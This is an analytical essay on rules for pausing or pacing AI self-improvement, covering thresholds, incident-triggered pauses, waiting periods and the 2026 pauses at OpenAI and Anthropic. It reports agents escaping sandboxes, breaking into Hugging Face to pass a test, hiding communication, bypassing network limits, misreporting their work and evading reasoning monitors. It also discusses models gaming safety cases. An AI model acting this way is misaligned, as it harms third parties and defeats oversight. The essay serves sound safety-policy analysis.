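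Conitzer welcomes some help from AI with alignment research but thinks that handing over all of it, at every level, would defeat the purpose. The AI that took over the research would be the last system people aligned themselves, so they would have to align it correctly first. He thinks RSI should wait until people have a coherent way to think about the possible outcomes, which he believes nobody has yet.

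### Whether this amounts to a permanent ban

A developer could fairly object that it can't meet a standard nobody is able to define. If the experts in the working group could not agree on a short list, "restart when it is safe" may in practice mean never, and the rule's supporters should openly defend a permanent ban.

Supporters of a halt reply that people can know a standard hasn't been met without being able to write it out in full, because one unmet necessary condition is enough. If hostile agents can still break into power grids, for example, even someone who expects only the first level of outcome has a reason to wait. A halt is also easier to reverse than the mistake it is meant to prevent. Scher and colleagues want a treaty that allows for a halt lasting decades, because governments can shorten it if they later find they need less time.

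This is a good reason to begin a halt without a finished standard, but a weaker reason to continue one for decades, because researchers would have no agreed goal and governments would have no way to judge their progress. Such a halt would probably end for reasons unrelated to safety. A new government might withdraw, or leaders might fear a secret foreign project more than their own, which Scher and colleagues themselves foresee. The more likely danger is then that development would restart at an arbitrary time, with no more understanding than before.

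Negotiators could reduce that danger by agreeing on the easier conditions first. They could specify the level of cybersecurity they require and who would test it, then set dates for reviewing what is still missing. Meeting those conditions would give people something to work on while they try to formulate the rest, but it would not prove that RSI is safe.

### The numerical example with a stop at month 0

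If the developer stops at once, the process stays at model A, with a research speed-up of 2 and no overshoot. Even if the developer takes two months to react, it completes only 4 of the 12 months of research that model B needs. The result is the same in the accelerating and steady versions, so the developer doesn't need to know which one is real before acting.

The length of the halt then depends on the restart condition. If the condition requires as much safety research as humans alone would do in ten years, and model A doubles the speed of that research too, the halt lasts five years. Model E then arrives at month 71.25 in the accelerating version and month 84 in the steady one, instead of months 11.25 and 24. If nobody ever meets the condition, E never arrives.

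The halt does not change the gaps between models. In the accelerating version, C still follows three months after B, and D six weeks after C. If people still need six months to check each model, they fall behind at C, just as they would have without the halt. The five-year halt helps only if researchers use it to find faster checks or an alignment method that carries over from one model to the next, or if the restart comes with a speed limit. In the steady version, people already had enough time to check each model, so the halt was unnecessary.

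## Stop at a measured capability threshold unless safety is shown

A threshold rule lets a developer continue until a test shows that its model has a specified capability. The developer needs matching safeguards or a convincing safety case only after that point. The rule is meant to avoid the waste of halting at month 0, which stops development even if the next few models would have been harmless.

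Once a system crosses the threshold, the burden of proof shifts from critics, who had to justify stopping, to the developer, who must justify continuing. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a small-scale version of this shift already in use in the company's research clusters. When the monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

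Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework are voluntary frameworks for whole models. All three include thresholds for AI that automates or speeds up AI research.

### How Anthropic and OpenAI word their thresholds

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (effective July 8, 2026) gives two ways to cross the threshold. The first is that Anthropic's models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at a competitive cost (within a factor of 5). The second is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress that probably comes from automating research.

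Anthropic would recognise the second case by a doubling in the rate of progress. The new rate must be twice the rate the company would expect without significant AI help, and twice the fastest extended rate it has seen without such help. Automation must plausibly explain much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

Doubling the rate of progress is a demanding standard. Suppose that in a normal year computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold scale-up. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, for a scale-up of 9 × 9 = 81. Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily achieve that.

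Anthropic admits that its capability threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". In April it rewrote a phrase about compressing two years of progress into one because, it said, readers could take it to mean doubled productivity. In July it addressed a harder case, deciding that the threshold is not crossed if AI makes progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be but the overall rate stays constant or falls, since the trend might continue.

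In the steady version of the numerical example, models arrive at a constant pace, so under the July decision Anthropic would probably never count the threshold as crossed by this second route. In the accelerating version it would count the threshold as crossed, and it could act before month 9 if someone inside the company expected the doubling.

It is unclear how close Anthropic is to the threshold. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation. That sounds much like the second case. In October, METR's staff found that development at Anthropic was about twice as fast as a year earlier. But neither statement shows that the rate at which AI's abilities improve has doubled, as the threshold requires.

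OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks AI self-improvement alongside biological and chemical weapons and cyberattacks, and calls its highest level Critical. An online essay, *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, quotes the definition for self-improvement. A model is Critical if it is "a superhuman research-scientist agent", or if it produces a generational improvement in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024 and keeps up this speed "sustainably for several months". OpenAI gives the step from its model o1 to o3 as an example of a generational improvement, which would take about four weeks at this speed. If a model reached Critical, OpenAI would halt further development until it had specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard.

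The essay argues that both indicators come too late, and the numerical example supports this for the second one. To meet it, a generation that takes human researchers 12 months would have to appear within 2.4 months. In the accelerating version, model D is the first to do so. Work on D starts at month 9, so if "several months" means three, the trigger fires at month 12, three weeks after E has arrived. In the steady version, models arrive six months apart, so the trigger would never fire if OpenAI counted the calendar time between them.

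The rule could trigger earlier if it were tied to the arrival of a superhuman research scientist, because nobody would have to wait for several months of results. But such a system could probably already do most of what the rule is meant to prevent. The essay instead proposes halting development when a model succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two months, as evaluated by an independent body. That trigger would probably fire sooner, if someone can measure it.

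Anthropic sets its threshold at twice the normal rate of progress and OpenAI at five times, although the two companies don't measure quite the same thing. But OpenAI promises to halt at its threshold, which Anthropic mostly doesn't do.

### How the promises became weaker

The 2024 edition of Anthropic's policy still included a stronger promise, a "commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". In February 2026, version 3.0 replaced this with a list of what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do and a list of recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone. Anthropic (2026) presented the rewrite as keeping what had worked and making its decisions more transparent.

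Once AI can automate research, the industry list calls for a strong argument on three points:

- No user, even one backed by a leading state, becomes significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the model or stealing it.
- Malicious insiders, up to and including the chief executive, gain no significant help either.
- The models have not acquired dangerous goals, or are for some other reason unlikely to cause catastrophic harm on their own.

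Anthropic's own list is easier to satisfy. It includes ambitious security research, logs of all critical development work, systematic tests of how Claude behaves, and a published risk report that at least one outside expert reviews. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, notes that the company commits at this threshold to pursuing the relevant goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap. Anthropic calls those goals public targets, not hard commitments.

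Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It would then wait until it had a strong safety argument or no longer believed it had a significant lead. The second is when every competitor with a model that capable has strong safety measures. Anthropic would then wait until its own measures were at least as good.

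That leaves out cases where a careless rival is close behind. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing even then, but doesn't promise to. These cases, where people would most want a rule, may well be the norm, since Amodei thinks American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

Anthropic defends its policy change by arguing that pausing alone could make the world less safe, because "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". If so, an unconditional promise to pause would be a mistake, and dropping it openly is better than breaking it later. But Anthropic admits that this situation had not yet arisen when it changed the policy.

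OpenAI made its framework more flexible in 2025. The original version allowed OpenAI to release only models rated "medium" risk or lower after safeguards, and to continue developing only those rated "high" or lower. Under the revision described in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a model at the High level needs sufficient safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical level also needs them during development. A group of internal safety leaders reviews the safeguards, and the company's leadership makes the final decision.

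Fortune (2025) reported that, under the same revision, OpenAI might release even a model with "critical risk" if another lab had already released a similar one. This doesn't cancel the promise to halt development, but it lets the least careful company lower the release standard for the others.

### The first model at a Critical level

OpenAI has since had to apply its Critical level, though for cyberattacks and not self-improvement. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Here too, OpenAI promises to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards, as Fortune (2026) reported in July. Safety experts suggested to the magazine that OpenAI's models might already have reached that level.

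OpenAI began restricting Astra on August 7, and its *Path to Astra* confirmed on September 1 that the model had reached this level. Between those dates, OpenAI let some training and evaluation continue where it met new security requirements, but kept many other jobs paused until staff had moved them to safer systems. It also monitored all use of Astra with tools. Monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing needed to run the models it covers.

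This is a reasonable way to apply an if-then rule, since the rule is meant to let work continue once the safeguards exist. OpenAI also acted on early evidence instead of waiting 25 days for confirmation. But it both wrote the new requirements and judged whether it had met them. The rule as worded would have let OpenAI do less, because a company can specify adequate safeguards well before it has built them. OpenAI announced in August that it would revise the framework.

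### What a safety case has to prove

A company could ask for a safety case instead of listing the safeguards in advance. Anthropic moved toward this approach because it found fixed lists of controls too rigid. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, OpenAI has also introduced safety cases and requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. It accepts that this will slow its releases.

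Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a model secretly pursues goals of its own, and wants to reduce this to 1 percent before allowing training to continue. The odds that the model has such goals must fall from 1:4 to 1:99, so the evidence must be about 25 times as likely to come from a safe model as from an unsafe one. If every safe model passes a test, an unsafe one can pass no more than about 4 percent of the time for the test to be strong enough. Passing a test that a deceptive model passes half the time would only reduce the reviewer's estimate to 11 percent. Repeating the test wouldn't help much if the same trick worked each time.

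Existing methods may be far from this standard. If reliable alignment is as far off as Lifland thinks, no honest safety case for a superintelligent system could succeed soon. A strict threshold rule would then halt development for a long time, while a lenient one would let developers continue on weak evidence.

A defender of safety cases can answer that developers don't need to solve the whole problem at once. At first they can argue that a model is safe because it is too weak to do much harm, and they need evidence about its goals only later. For this reason, Anthropic expects that early safety cases about sabotage by AI may be relatively simple.

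This reply works better for low thresholds than for the one at which AI can replace a company's researchers. Anthropic warns that by then AI may have done much of the research behind the risk assessment and may be able to manipulate the evidence. Reviewers would have to consider whether the system they were examining had helped write its own safety case. So the threshold probably has to be low enough that developers can still argue a system is safe because it lacks the ability to cause serious harm.

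The result also depends on who judges the argument. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy normally decide, but the board and a separate trust must also approve if the argument relies heavily on comparing the company's risks with those of rivals. Anthropic thinks outside bodies should eventually decide which arguments are adequate.

OpenAI has signed agreements with four outside evaluators. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, while Apollo Research will study whether models could secretly work against their developers. Outside evaluators can make it harder for a company to accept a poor safety case, but under OpenAI's framework its leadership makes the final decision.

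### When a model has to pass

Many safety rules apply when a company releases a model to the public, which is too late if the model is already working on its successor.

OpenAI now divides a model's life into research, use by its own staff, and release, according to *Managing frontier AI risk*. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The review before internal use matters most here, because once a model passes it, staff can give the model access to the internet, Slack and OpenAI's source code.

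Even that review leaves a gap, because models can do useful work during the research stage. OpenAI had 10,000 agents work together on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics in an isolated research environment. A developer could presumably do the same for AI research. A rule for RSI would therefore need to require a test before a model does any substantial work on its successor, wherever that work takes place.

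The same gap could appear in law. In June, Amodei called for mandatory testing for several dangers, including automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). But Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* asks for a government power to "block or deter the deployment" of dangerous models. If deployment means release to customers, a company could comply with a block and still use the model for research.

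### Thresholds that apply to every developer

Both companies now want common rules, which would remove much of the competitive reason for weakening their own. Amodei's September plan has three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Finally, democratic governments would seek similar arrangements with authoritarian ones. Companies would take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and evaluators would confirm that they had, but Amodei stresses that training would not have to stop.

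OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made a similar case that month. Kumari's *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement* reports that he wants development to go only as fast as confidence in safety allows, and that he thinks the companies' voluntary frameworks could become widely mandated standards. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* quotes OpenAI as saying in a post that nobody should pursue full RSI "unless and until it can be done safely".

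On November 30, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed a more specific scheme. The industry would set limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, and raise those limits as safeguards improve and people's own abilities grow. Before crossing each threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI chose monitoring because it has found that models become harder to monitor as they become more capable.

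OpenAI would define the thresholds mainly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the *i*-th piece of a text with *N* pieces, then

perplexity = exp(−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) ÷ *N*), with *n* = *N*.

A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely continuations, so lower values are better. A rule can use this single number along with other tests. But perplexity misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, as Pachocki acknowledges, and labs can't easily compare their perplexity values with each other.

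The proposal also leaves enforcement and the role of governments open, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). It sets a trigger for halting and a burden of proof, but until those questions are settled, it gives nobody the power to order a halt.

### Loops that halt themselves

A developer could also program the rule into a self-improvement loop so that it stops automatically. *SAHOO* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Qwen3-8B, a small language model. The model revised its answers to 189 tasks in programming, mathematics and truthful question-answering for up to 20 cycles per task. After each cycle, the software measured how far the answers had drifted in meaning, vocabulary, structure and statistical pattern. It stopped the loop if drift passed a limit of 0.44, if the risk of losing earlier gains became too high,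 or if an answer satisfied none of the required constraints. It also stopped when the quality of the answers was no longer changing much.

Quality rose by 18.3 percent in programming and 16.8 percent in mathematics, with no constraint violations. It rose by only 3.8 percent in truthfulness, where the researchers counted 170 violations, more than half of them fabrications. Average drift stayed between 0.32 and 0.35. The paper contains conflicting figures for how many tasks settled before reaching the cycle limit, 27.5 percent in one place and 91.5 percent in another, so its stability results need some caution.

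This method reacts very quickly, so the loop can overshoot by only about one cycle. But the experiment is a long way from RSI, because the model improved its answers rather than building a successor. The drift limit also came from just 18 tasks with three cycles each. The truthfulness results suggest that honesty is harder to preserve than a constraint software can easily check, such as valid code. A more capable system might also learn to satisfy the drift measure while still drifting, or change the software that computes it.

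### The numerical example with a threshold at 8

Suppose the developer must halt when a model reaches a research speed-up of 8. In the accelerating version, model C triggers the rule at month 9. If the developer takes two months to react, it again has time to finish model D and most of the research for E.

In the steady version, C triggers the rule at month 12 and the stop takes effect at month 14. By then the developer has completed 2 × 8 = 16 of the 48 months of research that D needs, so no new model exists and the overshoot does little harm.

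The stop comes before the next model only if

reaction time < research needed for the next model ÷ research speed-up.

In the accelerating version, a threshold at 8 sets the limit at 12 ÷ 8 = 1.5 months. A threshold at 4 would allow three months, which is why some people want to set thresholds early.

OpenAI can stop a model's output in research within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞. Deciding to give the order takes longer. Anthropic allows itself 30 days to publish an analysis after it determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks, and it asks outside reviewers of its risk reports to comment within 30 days. If a halt had to wait for two such periods in a row, the reaction time would be about two months.

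A faster reaction would let the safety case do its work. Suppose the developer stops all research the moment C arrives, takes six months to make the case for each model from C onwards, and always succeeds:

| Model | Accelerating, no rule | Accelerating, with safety cases | Steady, no rule | Steady, with safety cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | month 9 | month 9 | month 12 | month 12 |
| D | month 10.5 | month 16.5 | month 18 | month 24 |
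| E | month 11.25 | month 23.25 | month 24 | month 36 |

In the accelerating version, requiring safety cases gives people the time they need to check each model, and E arrives at about the same time as it would in the steady version with no rule. In the steady version, the requirement delays E by a year, even though people would have had six months to check each model without it. The developer could save part of that year by starting each safety case while the model is still in training.

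## Stop after an incident

A developer following an incident rule stops only after something has visibly gone wrong, and fixes the cause before continuing. The rule doesn't require the developer to measure a model's ability in advance.

The rule is appealing because people can usually agree that an incident has happened. Anthropic has had to clarify its threshold for automated research twice this year, whereas nobody disputes that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. An incident can also persuade people who would ignore a forecast. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the attack a "warning shot". Members of Congress responded that month with the AI Kill Switch Act, which, according to Rep. Ted Lieu's office, would require companies to keep the ability to shut down, throttle or suspend their models. A stopping condition involves more than the ability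 to stop, and the companies' own pauses in 2026 are the best evidence of how the other parts work.

### The pauses of 2026

In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The models escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and 13, mainly to find a way to pass the test. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16 without knowing which model was responsible (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026). OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on July 19, and the company connected its models to the attack the next day.

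OpenAI first stopped frontier models on its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then decided job by job what could resume. It also quarantined the research model that had driven most of the attack. These steps were in addition to the two-week pause in reinforcement learning. OpenAI's largest planned run did not restart until August 28, after the company had put new safety and security requirements in place. Astra's skill at cyberattacks was a second reason for the slowdown, so it is unclear how long the incident alone would have delayed the run.

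Experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing for OpenAI's investigation probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. Diverting staff may have cost more. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that OpenAI paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security drive.

Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during cyber tests because an outside tester had set up the environment wrongly. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) adds a fourth case, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, whose testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

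Anthropic halted cyber evaluations that could reach the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that it also suspended higher-risk training environments for unreleased models for several weeks. Most reinforcement learning had resumed by August 31. That day Anthropic lifted the pause on external cyber evaluations and announced new rules for outside testers, although ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that Anthropic's investigation was unfinished.

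OpenAI's next pause followed an incident on September 20. An agent in training, which the company had meant to keep offline, bypassed its network limits and sent questions to an outside chatbot. In the report quoted in Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), OpenAI admits that its safety case had assumed the model couldn't reach the live internet. OpenAI permanently ended that run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models.

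Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, connects the pause to different incidents. Over the summer, OpenAI's agents went beyond their instructions while searching federal websites, and the company disclosed this on September 25, hours before the news of the pause. OpenAI's own report, which is probably the better guide to why it paused, links the decision to the September 20 incident.

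That pause ended on October 1, when training resumed without internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Before the restart, OpenAI had teams of agents look for further ways out and fixed the flaws they found. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* counts the 11 days from the incident, but training restarted only six days after the public announcement.

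OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in late September because of the model's general behaviour, and cited no particular incident. The company thought the model wasn't good enough at staying within its authorisation or at telling users what work it had done. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17 instead.

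| Who decided | Trigger | What stopped | How long | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | Attack on Hugging Face; later also Astra's hacking skill | Reinforcement learning on models for deployment; largest planned run | Two weeks; largest run until August 28 | New safety and security requirements |
| Anthropic, July | Unauthorised access during cyber tests | External cyber evaluations; higher-risk training environments | About a month; several weeks | Company review and new rules for testers |
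| OpenAI, September | Agent got round network limits | Training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models | Until October 1 | Repairs and a search for further flaws |
| OpenAI, late September | Model strayed from its authorisation | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Permanently | Release of GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17 |

Neither company has announced a general halt since. In November, employees of both were debating whether to stop training even more advanced models, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). Anthropic has postponed pretraining for its next model, but UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying no safety incident caused the delay.

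### How long it took to notice

OpenAI's agents first reached the internet without permission on May 26, and an internal team saw signs of this within days. The company linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack on July 20, 55 days after the first breach. That delay is close to the two-month reaction time in the numerical example, so the example may be less pessimistic than it looks.

OpenAI had an earlier chance to stop. On July 4 the agents overloaded an internal software service until it failed. The security team opened an incident, removed exposed credentials, rebuilt the service and let the cyber evaluations resume. But the leaders handling the response didn't know that agents had been using the service to exchange messages. By July 8 the agents had found another way to communicate and were back on the internet, and three days later they were inside Hugging Face's systems.

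Staff did respond to an incident before the serious harm, but the response failed because they repaired the damage without understanding its cause. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such missed signs. The evidence for May and June comes mostly from OpenAI. The outside investigators, from METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI control, spent six days at the company and concentrated on July 7 to 13 (METR, 2026).

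Detection has since improved. In September, OpenAI's monitoring caught the agent. Staff expected the run to stop automatically, but it didn't, and someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. That is far better than 55 days, but still slow when an agent can try many things in an hour.

Outsiders can't be relied on to notice an incident first. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not detected the activity. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions by its agents, in a review it began only after July. People may easily agree that an incident has happened once somebody finds it, but often only the company running the AI is in a position to look for one.

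### What stopped, and who decided to restart

Most of the pauses were narrow. In August, OpenAI continued smaller training runs, evaluations and product work. Anthropic's measures covered particular tests and training environments. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra stopped only its release to customers.

The September pause came closest to a halt in RSI because it also covered the use of finished models with tools, which is how agents do most of their research. But it was very short. A company can probably tolerate stopping nearly everything for a week or two, or a few things for longer, though four cases are too few to establish a pattern.

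In every case, the company that had the incident also set the condition for restarting and judged whether it had met that condition. OpenAI's condition in September was fairly specific. Staff had to confirm that they had closed the gap and then test the system for other gaps. But the public learned of the restart three weeks after it happened. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood reported further weaknesses they had found in an earlier review, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

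Closing a gap also does not explain why the agent looked for it. OpenAI's training had already penalised the September behaviour correctly, and the agent did it anyway. OpenAI responded by abandoning that model, a stronger step than repairing the network. A good incident rule would require evidence that the gap is closed and evidence of why the agent looked for it, and would have somebody outside the company check both.

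### How serious an incident must be

California has sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general counts the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro. If OpenAI had taken a separate two-week pause after each one, it would have stopped for 160 weeks, or about three years. Some of the 80 were presumably minor. In one small case OpenAI described, a model told to post its results only on Slack also submitted them to a public GitHub project, because the task's instructions said to.

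A workable rule therefore needs a minimum level of severity, which removes much of its simplicity. People would have to decide whether to count an agent that copies only public data, or one that tries to break in and fails. They would also have to decide whether to blame the model, the people who configured the test, or both, as Anthropic did for its incidents.

The rule also gives companies a reason not to look for incidents, because a developer that searches its records thoroughly will find more of them and have to stop more often than a careless rival. Regulators could reduce this problem by requiring every developer to keep and search the same kinds of records, and by punishing concealment more heavily than the incident itself.

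### Whether small failures come before large ones

The main objection to waiting for an incident is that the first visible failure might be the catastrophe. A weak system that tries to escape its limits will probably get caught, but a stronger one might recognise that a small violation would lead people to stop it, and behave well until it could succeed at something larger. Misbehaviour can also stay hidden without the system planning it, because if a company trains away every kind its monitors detect, any that remains will tend to be the kind they miss.

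The 2026 record is a good but limited reply. Incidents came while people still supervised the research and could shut the systems down. The Hugging Face agents were noisy enough to crash a service, and they wrote out their reasoning in words investigators could read. Some refused to take part on ethical grounds. OpenAI found that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. The agents were trying to pass a test, and there is little sign that they were pursuing power for its own sake.

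This shows that mid-2026-level systems can give small warnings. It is weaker evidence about their successors, and the record includes only the failures that people eventually found. Anthropic admits that its pre-release audits "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present", and it expects monitoring to become harder as models advance.

OpenAI's newer models give mixed evidence. In tests that imitated the conditions of the July attack, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into forbidden systems 56 percent of the time, while Astra never did. Astra may be better behaved, or the result may be partly due to it recognising the tests. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that in some tests GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading the monitors that read a model's reasoning. GPT-6.2 Astra is also the first model OpenAI has released at its High level for self-improvement,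 one below Critical. Fewer incidents from such a model would be welcome but hard to interpret.

Companies should stop when an incident reveals a fault they don't understand, but the record gives much less support for treating a period without incidents as permission to continue.

### The numerical example with an incident rule

Suppose models B and C each have an independent 50 percent chance of causing a visible incident. The chance that neither does is 0.5 × 0.5 = 25 percent, so the rule triggers before model D in 75 percent of cases. If C's chance falls to 25 percent, the rule triggers before D in 1 − 0.5 × 0.75 = 62.5 percent of cases.

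The incident also has to happen early enough. Suppose each incident happens as soon as the model starts work, and the reaction time is again two months. In the accelerating version, an incident with B at month 6 leads to a stop at month 8, before C is ready. An incident with C at month 9 leads to a stop at month 11, two weeks after D arrives. Only an incident with B can lead to a stop before D arrives, so the chance of stopping in time is 50 percent. In the steady version, either incident leaves enough time.

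| C's chance of an incident | Rule triggers before D | Stops in time, accelerating | Stops in time, steady |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 50% | 75% |
| 25% | 62.5% | 50% | 62.5% |

These figures assume the two chances are independent, which favors the rule. If the same weakness in monitoring hides failures in both models, C adds little protection. In the extreme case, either both models have a visible incident or neither does, and the rule triggers only 50 percent of the time.

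C's chance could fall to 25 percent because C is safer than B or because it hides its failures better. The rule triggers equally often in both cases, but a missed stop is harmless if C is safer and could be disastrous if C is hiding its failures.

A stop that comes in time may still achieve little if it is as short as the stops of 2026. Suppose an incident with B halts the accelerating version at month 8, and the developer restarts two weeks later with nothing else changed. C then arrives at month 9.5, D at month 11 and E at month 11.75. Each arrives two weeks later than it would have without the rule, but people get no extra time between models to check them.

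## Limit the speed instead of stopping

A speed limit lengthens the gaps between successive models, whereas a two-week stop leaves later gaps as short as before. With a speed limit, nobody has to decide what would justify a stop or a restart. But developers move more slowly all the time, even when the slower pace turns out to have been unnecessary.

Supporters of limiting the speed of AI development call this approach pacing. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, the policy researcher Anton Leicht (2026) contrasts it with a pause, which he considers a blunder if developers later have to resume from a worse position. With pacing, people would choose how fast development goes and slow it down when going faster would overwhelm their institutions. Leicht complained that nobody knew what this would mean in practice. Two fairly detailed answers now exist: waiting periods and caps on research computing.

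### Waiting periods

Amodei includes a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement (RSI) among his five principles for federal legislation. He argues that much of what counts as RSI is unremarkable. For years, Anthropic has used AI to write code for filtering data and to speed up the mathematics on its chips. A law therefore needs a principled line somewhere between such routine uses and a model that builds its successor alone.

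His answer, which Lifland quotes in full, is a waiting period. For perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, a company could not use a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve the capabilities of future frontier models. A qualified agency could lengthen the period substantially. The agency would mainly need to know when the company finished a model and how the company then used it, and wouldn't have to decide how much automation is dangerous.

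The phrase "significantly greater capabilities" could create a loophole. A developer could improve its model slightly every two weeks, argue that no single step is significant, and have a much better model after six months without ever having to wait.

The AI Futures Project's version, a deployment lag, avoids this problem. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (Lifland and Dean, writing as elifland and romeo, 2026) defines a lag of X months as a rule that AI research may use only models at least X months old, or models no more capable than those the company had trained X months ago. Under this rule, a developer gains nothing by taking small steps. The paper also describes a freeze, which bars models above a chosen level of capability from AI research altogether.

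In August the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggested a lag of perhaps nine months, at least three times as long as Amodei's. Besides slowing progress, a lag that long would probably lead companies to release models to the public before using them in their own research, giving society more time to respond. The lag would also delay the point at which an AI could sabotage research or train the next model to share its goals.

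But if a lag applies only to the developer's own staff, a rival could buy access to the new model and immediately use it for AI research. Delaying the customer release too would prevent this, but the public would lose its early look at the model.

### The numerical example with a three-month wait

Suppose the developer must wait three months before a new model may help with research, and meanwhile uses the best model already allowed. In the accelerating version, model B still arrives at month 6. C needs 12 months of research. From month 6 to month 9 the developer works at double speed with A's help and completes 6 of them. B then quadruples the speed, so the other 6 take a month and a half and C arrives at month 10.5. B remains the best model allowed for the next three months, long enough to complete the 12 months of research that D needs. D therefore arrives at month 13.5, just as C becomes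 available. C speeds up research eightfold, so E follows at month 15.

Each wait delays the next model by less than three months, because research continues during the wait. Häggström counted every wait in full, so his figure of 84 days for Anthropic's promise is an upper limit.

The wait does keep the models from bunching up as month 12 approaches. In any three-month period, the developer can use only the models that existed at its start, so it can finish only a limited number of new ones.

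The process still accelerates. The gaps between models shrink from 6 months to 4.5, then 3, then 1.5, and people who need six months to check each model still fall behind at C. A fixed wait slows the process less and less because the developer gets more done during it. The same wait allows 6 months' worth of research with A's help, 12 with B's, and 24 with C's. Lengthening the wait would help, but in this version six-month gaps require a speed-up of 2, so the developer could never use B for research, which amounts to a freeze.

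In the steady version, C, D and E arrive at months 13.5, 21 and 28.5 instead of 12, 18 and 24. Each gap grows from 6 months to 7.5, although people already had enough time to check each model.

The AI Futures Project thinks that people who doubt rapid RSI might accept a lag, since they would expect it to have little effect. The example partly supports this. The lag stretches the time from B to E by 71 percent in the accelerating version and only 25 percent in the steady one. But if the sceptics are right and progress is steady, the lag still delays E by 4.5 months, compared with 3.75 months in the accelerating version.

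### Anthropic's 14 days

Anthropic's 14-day wait applies to any model that advances the frontier. It bars only capabilities research, so work on alignment, security and safety can continue.

Amodei calls the 14-day delay an experiment. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving*, he argues that even a limited delay keeps a new model from starting on the next generation immediately, and says that Anthropic may lengthen it. Lifland considers 14 days "non-negligible" and useful practice, while Häggström treats it as almost nothing. It is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends for everyone.

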